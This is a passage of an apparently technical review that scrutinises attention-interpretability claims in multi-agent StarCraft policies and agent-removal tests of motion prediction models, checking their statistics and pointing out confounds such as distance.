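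We can estimate how many seeds would be enough with a standard formula that Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied to a single-agent grid game. In that game, detecting a 20-point difference in success rate between two kinds of agent took 3 pairs of training runs, a 10-point difference took 11, and a 5-point difference took 43. For an effect of size $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the number needed is about

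$$7.85\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2},$$

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the true preferences equal the averages in the matrix, it would take 56 seeds to detect the Strike unit's preference, 77 for the Vanguard's and 18 for the Support unit's.

There is some further evidence for the Strike unit's preference. It favoured Support in four of five seeds with three units a side, and in four of five with nine a side. If each seed were a coin flip, at least eight of the ten would favour Support about 5% of the time. However, the teams trained with nine units a side won only 11% of their battles, so a fairly consistent preference can coexist with poor teamwork.

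An earlier analysis with three seeds found the opposite preference, for the Vanguard. If those three runs are among the five, at least two of the three favoured Support, so a single run was enough to tip their average towards the Vanguard. On the accompanying poster, Hong concludes that "a 3-seed routing claim is not a claim." The same caution applies to the rise of about 0.04 that Sun and colleagues interpreted in one StarCraft battle. Even the most consistent row of Hong's matrix varied by more than that, although its variation was between seeds rather than within a battle.

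Hong does not specify which moments the averages come from. If they come from ordinary battles, distance and survival could explain part of the pattern. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the original version of the benchmark, agents observe only living allies within a fixed sight range. If the same is true here, the only visible ally gets a weight of 1 whatever its role. Suppose a Medivac weights visible allies equally, but the Marauder is dead or out of view 27% of the time and the Marine is always visible. The Medivac's average weight on the Marine would be $0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 1 = 0.635$, almost exactly the value in the matrix.

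The preferred role also changed with the architecture. Without the self-attention block, the Strike unit gave the Vanguard an average weight of 0.751 and Support 0.249, and the Vanguard received more weight in four of five seeds. Hong suggests that cross-attention concentrates the weights while the self-attention block influences which ally gets them.

Another possible explanation is that the ally tokens in the full network have already exchanged information, so a unit that attends to Support's token may partly be collecting information about the Vanguard. Without the block, each token describes only one ally, which makes the weights easier to interpret. The preference is stronger in that smaller network and contradicts the prediction. But the smaller network also has less capacity and won fewer battles, so its units may have learned different tactics.

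### Three zeros in the concentration score

Hong measures how role-specific the attention is by the standard deviation of the matrix entries. The published score is 0.246 for the full network and 0.055 for a similar matrix calculated from gradients in the flat network with labels. Hong bases the claim that attention is 4.5 times more concentrated on these two scores. The formula on Hong's poster leaves out the diagonal, and the paper describes the score as zero when attention is uniform, but the published matrix doesn't give 0.246 under that definition.

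The six real entries average 0.5. They differ from it by 0.027, 0.065 and 0.133, with each difference occurring once above and once below, so their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(0.027^2 + 0.065^2 + 0.133^2)}{6}} \approx 0.087.$$

If we count the three zeros on the diagonal as well, the nine entries average 1/3 and their squares add up to 1.545. The standard deviation is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.545}{9} - \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2} \approx 0.246,$$

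which matches the published score. With the zeros included, perfectly uniform attention would score

$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.5^2}{9} - \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2} \approx 0.236.$$

Nearly all of the 0.246 therefore comes from the fact that units don't attend to themselves as allies.

Calculating the score separately for each seed would raise it, because opposite preferences in different seeds would no longer cancel. But given the standard deviations in the matrix, the average without the zeros could not be higher than about 0.2, so this would not explain the discrepancy.

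The zeros also distort comparisons between networks. For three roles and rows that sum to one, the score with zeros, $s_9$, and the score without them, $s_6$, are related by

$$s_6^2 = \frac{3}{2}\left(s_9^2 - \frac{1}{18}\right).$$

Hong reports 0.286 for the network without self-attention. If that score also includes the zeros, the score for the real entries alone is 0.198, more than twice the full network's 0.087, although the published scores differ by only a sixth. In a second task, a grid game with three roles and three seeds, the published score is 0.252. Hong treats its closeness to 0.246 as a replication, but if both scores include the zeros, two networks with no role preferences would both have scored 0.236.

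We can't correct the 4.5 ratio because Hong does not describe in enough detail how the 0.055 was obtained. Hong also reports that ranking the networks by entropy gives the same order. But in the full network's average matrix, each row's entropy is at least 94% of its maximum, so the average split is close to even by that measure too.

### Clustered and spread scenes

To test the effect of position, Hong built two fixed scenes. In the clustered scene, the allies are near one landmark, and in the spread scene, each is at a different one. Formation sensitivity is the largest change in attention to any ally slot $s$ between the two:

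$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_s \left|a_s^{\text{clustered}} - a_s^{\text{spread}}\right|.$$

With two allies in view, one gains exactly as much attention as the other loses, so this measures how much attention moves from one to the other. It averaged 0.024 for the Strike unit, 0.066 for the Vanguard and 0.074 for Support. The difference between the Vanguard and Support is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so Hong calls the prediction about the Vanguard a tie.

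Based on the role-routing matrix, if attention depended only on role, exchanging the two allies would move 0.054 of the Strike unit's attention, 0.130 of the Vanguard's and 0.266 of the Support unit's. These figures are about two to four times the formation shifts. This is the study's best evidence that role matters more than position. However, it assumes that distance did not affect the matrix, and the formation shifts may understate the effect of distance.

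Attention can depend entirely on distance and still show no formation sensitivity. Suppose a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 2$ sets the weights. If both allies are at distance 1 in the clustered scene and at distance 4 in the spread scene, the weights are equal in both scenes and the sensitivity is zero. If the distances are 1 and 2 in the clustered scene and 3 and 4 in the spread scene, the closer ally's weight rises from 0.59 to 0.71, a shift of 0.11 that would be larger than any of the three averages. The sensitivity depends on how the two allies' distances compare in each scene, and Hong does not report those distances.

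The paper and Hong's poster also describe the shifts differently. The paper places them in cross-attention, the source of the matrix, but the poster places them in self-attention among the allies. If the poster is right, the shifts and the matrix come from different layers, so we can't compare them in this way.

Hong compared spatial information with role labels more directly in the flat network with labels. For the Strike unit, the network's preferred action was 5.8 times as sensitive to small changes in spatial features as to small changes in role labels. The ratio was 2.3 for the Vanguard and 3.7 for Support. Real labels never change by small amounts, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the effect of swapping two labels. The paper doesn't report such ratios for the full network, where they would be more relevant.

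### The 14-point drop without role labels

The win rate of the version without role labels was 14.0 percentage points lower than that of the full version. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the version without labels also used one shared policy for all three units, whereas the full version had a separate policy for each role.

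Separate policies provide information about roles even without labels, because a network that controls only Medivacs can specialise in healing. A shared policy without labels must infer the unit's type from the rest of the observation. The drop may therefore come from agents failing to infer their own role, which has little to do with how they divide attention between allies.

Hong treats the 14 points as an upper limit on the effect of the labels, but this is true only if sharing a policy does not itself help. Sharing might help, since a shared policy learns from three times as much data per parameter, and the labels' effect could then exceed 14 points. Training the full network with separate policies and blank labels would settle this.

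Hong made that comparison for the flat networks, where labels added only 1.6 points, well within the noise. That result may not apply to attention. If the allies are always listed in the same order, a flat network can learn which input position describes which ally. An attention layer treats the ally tokens interchangeably, so it needs a label or another feature to tell a Marauder from a Medivac.

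Policies may also be able to infer roles without labels. In a different StarCraft task, *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) tested how well a probe could predict unit type from a policy's internal state. Masking unit type in the observation reduced the probe's accuracy from about 0.74 to 0.49, still well above the one-third expected by chance.

### Occlusion with only two allies

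Hong also blanked each ally's token in turn and measured the resulting KL divergence in the agent's policy. The correlation between these effects and the attention weights was 0.655 across the matrix. It rose to 0.976 after row normalisation, which preserves the relative sizes of each role's effects but removes differences in how much each role depends on its allies overall. For example, if a Medivac reacted strongly to losing either ally and a Marine hardly reacted to either, the normalised correlation would not reflect that difference.

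The correlation of 0.976 is also less impressive than it looks. Each unit has two allies and the weights in its row sum to one, so each row has one free number and the whole matrix has only three. The Support unit's row is the furthest from an even split and accounts for 78% of the squared deviations. If Hong correlated the average matrices, the result would still be 0.88 even if only the Support unit depended more on one ally than the other, and blanking either ally had the same effect on the Strike unit, and likewise on the Vanguard.

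Hong does not specify whether the correlation includes the zeros on the diagonal. If it does, occlusion effects that were equal for every pair of roles would correlate at 0.96 with the attention matrix. The zeros could also have inflated the correlation of 0.655.

The effects were modest in the full network, with a maximum divergence of about 0.08, roughly enough to turn an even choice between two actions into a 70:30 one. For the flat network with labels, the maximum was about 5.6 with nine units a side, and the most influential ally slot varied from seed to seed. Hong concludes that the flat network responds to its allies without organising that response by role. But the flat network won only 6% of those battles, so it may not have learned much coordination. In either network, blanking a token removes an ally's role and position together, so even a perfect correlation between the effect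 of blanking and attention would be compatible with both explanations.

### Swapping roles at fixed positions

The missing experiment is to swap two allies' roles while keeping every position the same. For example, we could record a Marine's attention with a Marauder on its left and a Medivac on its right, then swap the two and record it again. If attention depends on position, the Medivac will get the weight the Marauder had on the left, whereas if it depends on role, each unit will keep its own weight.

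Suppose the ally on the left gets 0.70 of the attention when it is the Marauder and 0.60 when it is the Medivac. The left position averages 0.65, or 0.15 above an even split. The Marauder gets 0.70 on the left and 0.40 on the right, so it averages 0.55, or 0.05 above an even split. Position would matter three times as much as role in this scene. If Marauders were usually on the left in recorded battles, much of the position effect would appear in a role-routing matrix as an effect of their role.

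The experiment looks practical. *SMACv2* (2022), the benchmark that Hong adapted, lets researchers control unit types and starting positions with a small piece of code. The published network also has no memory, so its response to an observation doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

Swapping only the labels would be even easier. Fan and colleagues did this with their robot team, but they measured task success, not attention. In StarCraft, this would create an ally with a Medivac's label and a Marauder's other characteristics, which the policy never encountered in training. Swapping the actual units avoids this problem, and comparing the two swaps would show whether the policy recognises roles by their labels or by something else.

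We should also record how each swap changes the action probabilities, since attention could depend on an ally's role without affecting the action. Repeating the swap with one ally near and the other far would make it a form of the crossed test of distance and partnership. We should report the results for each seed separately, because an average could suggest equal attention to both allies even if every policy clearly favoured one. The Vanguard's attention to the Strike unit averaged 0.565 with a standard deviation of 0.203, so some policies may strongly favour the Strike unit while others favour Support.

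## What removing road users shows about motion prediction models

Motion prediction models forecast where a car, cyclist or pedestrian will go over the next few seconds. They do not choose actions, so tests on them are not direct evidence about any policy. But many of them attend to surrounding agents much as team policies do, and researchers have tested them by removing agents from thousands of recorded scenes. The recordings include the path each road user actually took, so researchers can check whether removing an agent changes a forecast and whether it makes the forecast more or less accurate.

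### Use, benefit and real influence

Suppose a model forecasts the path of one car while another agent is nearby. The model uses that agent if the forecast changes when we remove it. Using it is beneficial if the forecast is closer to the true path with the agent than without it. The agent had real influence if the driver would have driven differently in its absence. These can come apart:

| Situation | Does the model use the agent? | Does that improve the forecast? | Did the agent influence the driver? |
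|---|---|---|---|
| Distant parked cars help the model work out where the road runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two cars slow for the same traffic light, and the model predicts one from the other | Yes | Yes | No |
| A driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the model ignores | No | No | Yes |
| A driver slows a little for a cyclist, and the model forecasts a full stop | Yes | No | Yes |

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for scoring how strongly two drivers interact. The method gave a high score to two cars in parallel lanes that were both reacting to a traffic light.

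Attention weights alone are not enough to answer any of these questions. As in a policy, a heavily weighted agent may have little effect on the output. The weight also cannot show whether using the agent improves the forecast, because the network computes it before the outcome is known. Two scenes with the same history get the same weights, but the driver may turn in one and go straight on in the other, so the same neighbour could improve one forecast and worsen the other. Nor can the weight show whether one car really influences another, because two cars can move in the same way whether one is reacting to the other or both are reacting to a light that is missing from the model's input.

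### Random neighbours and basketball players

Around 2020, several motion predictors had layers designed to model interactions, and their developers partly credited these layers for good results. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tested this by calculating a Shapley value for each neighbour, using the model's forecasting error as the quantity to divide up. They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target agent. Their social interaction score is

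$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \phi_j\big],$$

where $\phi_j$ is neighbour $j$'s contribution to accuracy and the average runs over scenes. They used the largest contribution because usually only a few neighbours matter at any moment.

The score was close to zero on two datasets of mostly pedestrians and one of city driving. Random agents copied in from another time or scene scored almost the same as real neighbours. Removing every neighbour left the average error of one model, Trajectron++, unchanged at 0.49 on the driving data.

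In recordings of professional basketball, by contrast, removing the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s error from 4.86 to 6.62, or 36%. The error rose by 57% for a version with a separate connection to each neighbour. The models could therefore learn to use neighbours when the data made them useful enough for prediction.

Taking the maximum inflates the score, because in a group of neighbours one will often look helpful by chance. Scores near zero are therefore more convincing, but the basketball comparison is uneven because it sets the best of ten neighbours against a single random agent. The rise in error after removing everyone does not have this problem, so it is better evidence.

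Makansi and colleagues point out that pedestrians may have influenced one another even where the score is low, because the models may have failed to learn that influence. The basketball result also can't separate coordination from proximity, because the score can come from a teammate, an opponent or the ball, and a defender usually stays close to the player he is marking.

### Asking people which road users matter

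Real influence is hard to measure because nobody can replay the same traffic with one car missing, so *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) relied on human judgment. Five labellers watched each 20-second recording from a self-driving car and marked every agent "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way." An agent needed only one vote to count as causal, because the researchers preferred including too many agents to missing any. On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were labelled causal, and 24% of those had only one vote.

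The researchers then removed agents and had several models forecast the self-driving car's path. Each model gave six possible paths, and its error was the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. If $e_i$ is the error in scene $i$ and $e_i'$ is the error after the removal, the sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i' - e_i|.$$

The absolute value of the change matters because removing agents often reduced the error. Removing all non-causal agents raised the average error of one model, MultiPath++, by only 0.019 metres, from 0.376 to 0.395. But the average absolute change was 0.141 metres. Scenes where the error rose therefore contributed 0.080 to that average, and scenes where it fell contributed 0.061. Across the models, the average absolute change was between 25% and 38% of the original error, even though no labeller thought the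 removed agents mattered.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models had partly learned to infer the shape of the road from other vehicles instead of from the map. After the removal, some forecasts broke traffic rules, and in one scene a model predicted that the car would turn right in the middle of a straight road.

Removing the causal agents lowered MultiPath++'s error in 42.7% of scenes. This is surprising because even a perfect model should tend to do worse in this test. If a car stopped for a pedestrian and we delete the pedestrian, a perfect model would forecast that the car drives on, but its error would be measured against the recorded stop. When a forecast improves without a causal agent, the model was probably not using that agent well.

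Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) raise two objections to the labels in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. The first is that the labels miss indirect influence, as when one pedestrian slows a second, who then slows a third. The labelling policy did not require people to trace such chains, so in a queue of cars they only had to mark the one directly in front. The second objection is that several agents can matter together even if none matters alone. In a simulated crowd, removing more than two individually non-causal neighbours often changed a pedestrian's course. Some of the models' sensitivity to agents labelled non-causal could therefore be correct.

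Researchers can also measure an agent's real influence in simulation by running the same scene with and without it. Rahimi and colleagues did this and compared the true effect of each removal with its effect on six models' forecasts. The average discrepancy was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal neighbours and 0.33 to 0.73 for causal ones. The strongest of the older models tended to underestimate the influence of causal neighbours, especially when it was indirect.

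The small discrepancy for non-causal neighbours is easy to achieve, since a model that ignored every neighbour would have none. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) make the same point about robustness scores in *Curb Your Attention*. Their model, CRiTIC, has a gate that blocks attention to agents that a second network classifies as non-causal. With a strict gate, its sensitivity to removing non-causal agents was 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for MTR, the model it was built on. But its error in unaltered scenes was also higher, at 0.389 compared with 0.339. Using other agents less may explain part of the robustness, but it doesn't explain all of it, because CRiTIC was still less sensitive than the other models when the gate was fully open.

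### Attention and the predicted path

Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of attention in this group in *Importance is in your attention*. They took a trained motion predictor and scored each agent by the length of the vector it contributed to the self-driving car's representation. This score is close to the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used for language models.

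In 2,000 driving scenes, the researchers removed the agent with the highest score and measured how far the car's predicted path moved. The correlation between the score and this movement was 0.477. For the agents ranked second and third, it was 0.341 and 0.211.

They also measured the change in forecasting error, but the printed table seems to contain a mistake. It gives a correlation of 0.228 for the top agent, which is 0.477 squared, after rounding. The same relation holds in every row, so two columns have probably been swapped. If so, the real correlation with the change in error is 0.128. The score would then account for about 23% of the variation in how far the path moved, but less than 2% of the variation in how much the error changed. Even with the printed figure, the score is a much better guide to how much the model uses an agent than to how much that agent helps the forecast.

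The study also used the model's forecast of its own car's path as a stand-in for a planner's decision, and a real planner might react differently. The scores were highest for agents directly in front of the car, and removing a vehicle just ahead will often change the forecast. A score based only on position could therefore have produced much of the correlation.

### Helpful agents and harmful ones

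In *Super Agents and Confounders* (April 2026), Jost, Paparusso and colleagues examined newer models and separated the agents that improved a forecast from those that made it worse. They calculated a Shapley value for each agent, based on how much probability the model gave to the true path. They called agents that raised this probability "Super Agents" and agents that lowered it "Confounding Agents". They then ran each model with all agents, with only the helpful ones, and with none. The first three columns of numbers show the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest predicted one.

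| Model | All agents | Only helpful agents | No agents | Share of the helpful agents' gain lost by adding the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |

For QEANet, including the helpful agents reduced the error by 0.155 metres compared with no agents, but adding the others raised it again by 0.092 metres. The harm was greater on new scenes than on the training scenes, which suggests that QEANet had memorised irrelevant details. The paper presents harmful agents as a general flaw, but the last two rows support this only weakly. Including every agent barely increased the error for MTR and EDA, at least in the scenes the researchers analysed, which had 24 agents or fewer.

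The middle column also makes the possible improvement look larger than it is, because the researchers used the true path to decide which agents were helpful. Suppose a forecast made without neighbours is 1 metre too far to the left. One parked car shifts it half a metre to the right, and another shifts it half a metre to the left. With both cars or neither, the error is 1 metre. If we keep only the car that turned out to help, the error falls to half a metre, although neither car provided any information about the driver. A model on the road can't select agents this way, because the true path hasn't happened yet. The comparison between all agents and none involves no such selection, so QEANet's improvement from 1.116 to 1.053 is better evidence that other agents were useful overall.

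Jost and colleagues also trained QEANet five times from different seeds and counted how many of the five models each agent was helpful to. If a coin flip had determined each result, all five models would agree on about 6% of agents. The actual agreement was close to the paper's random baseline. Results for a single trained model were consistent when the researchers repeated its forecasts with different inference seeds, so randomness at inference doesn't explain the low agreement between models.

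This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain an architecture by studying one trained model. However, the count shows only whether an agent helped or harmed, not by how much, so a distant parked car that makes almost no difference counts as much as the car in front. The five models might agree about the few agents with large effects and disagree about the rest, so weighting the count by effect size would make it more informative.

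Similarly, *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found that the objects that affected a driving model's predictions did not necessarily make them more accurate. The researchers erased objects one at a time from camera images and filled the gaps with realistic background. The model, Alpamayo 1, is closer to a policy than the others here because it predicts a path for its own car, but the researchers did not use it to drive. Erasing an object brought the best prediction closer to the true path in 49.3% of cases. Among the objects with the largest effects, the correlation between the size of the effect and the change in accuracy was only 0.03.

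Random variation between two runs would by itself improve the prediction about half of the time, so the figure of 49.3% is not very surprising. This variation was considerable in the study, where only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three for influence stayed there across three random seeds.

### Removing labelled agents from MTR

Jost and colleagues also repeated the *CausalAgents* test. Removing the causal agents changed MTR's error by 61.7%, and removing the non-causal ones changed it by 12.7%. These figures are the average absolute change as a percentage of the original error, so they count forecasts that improved as well as those that got worse. As in the pedestrian example, a perfect model would also show a large change when causal agents disappear.

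The difference between the two figures is much larger than in the original study, where MultiPath++ had sensitivities of 40.6% and 37.5%. It is also large given that the smaller change came from removing many more agents, since most agents are non-causal. The figures depend on the setup, though. Ahmadi and colleagues measured 19.5% and 21.5% for MTR after removing non-causal agents in two versions of the test.

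When Jost and colleagues compared the labels with their Shapley values, causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecasts, and many made them worse. This is compatible with the removal result, because the removal test measures how much an agent changes MTR's forecast, while the sign of the Shapley value shows whether the agent makes the forecast more accurate. The removal result therefore doesn't establish that MTR had learned which agents matter. MTR may respond strongly to a cyclist at a junction and still often be wrong about what the driver will do.

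### What happens without a control for distance

None of these studies compares causal and non-causal agents at the same distance. This matters because the human labels are closely related to distance. In *CausalAgents*, causal agents averaged 28.4 metres from the self-driving car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. If 13% of agents are causal, the non-causal ones must average about 52.5 metres.

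In one test, Roelofs and colleagues controlled for the number of agents by removing only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones in the scene. The average sensitivity was 0.051 metres, while removing the causal agents gave 0.145 metres, 2.8 times as much. But the non-causal agents were chosen at random, so they would usually have been farther away than the causal ones. If an agent's effect on the forecast halved every 16 metres, an agent at 28.4 metres would have 2.8 times the effect of one at 52.5 metres. A model that responded only to distance could therefore produce a difference of this size.

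The models were usually less sensitive to removing non-causal agents when the nearest removed agent was farther away, although the pattern was noisier for one of the three architectures. Distance therefore seems to matter even among agents that supposedly have no influence. Similarly, objects that took up more of the image tended to have larger effects on Alpamayo 1, but image size is only a rough sign of closeness because a distant bus can look as large as a nearby pedestrian.

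Tolstaya and colleagues came closest to testing distance as a rival explanation. Their interaction score is the mutual information between two vehicles' future paths, which measures how much knowing one path would change the forecast of the other. They removed all but the highest-scoring vehicles and forecast the self-driving car's path, then repeated the test keeping the nearest vehicles instead. Choosing vehicles by score gave better forecasts when they kept up to four, but choosing by distance did better when they kept more.

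This shows that the nearest few vehicles are not always the most useful for a forecast. In one scene, choosing by distance picked out cars several lanes away, while choosing by score picked out those ahead and behind in the same lane. But the test compares two ways of choosing vehicles rather than two vehicles at the same distance, and it measures how much vehicles help the forecast, not how much attention the model gives them.

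The removal studies can show that a model depends on other agents, and sometimes that this dependence makes its forecasts worse, but without a control for distance they cannot show that the model uses anything other than closeness to identify which agents matter. With the public labels from *CausalAgents*, we could test this by separately removing a causal agent and a non-causal one at a similar distance and position, then comparing how much the forecast changes. Suitable pairs may be scarce at short range, where a moving vehicle is likely to be causal. A difference could still reflect avoidance instead of coordination, since the labels cover anyone a driver reacts to.
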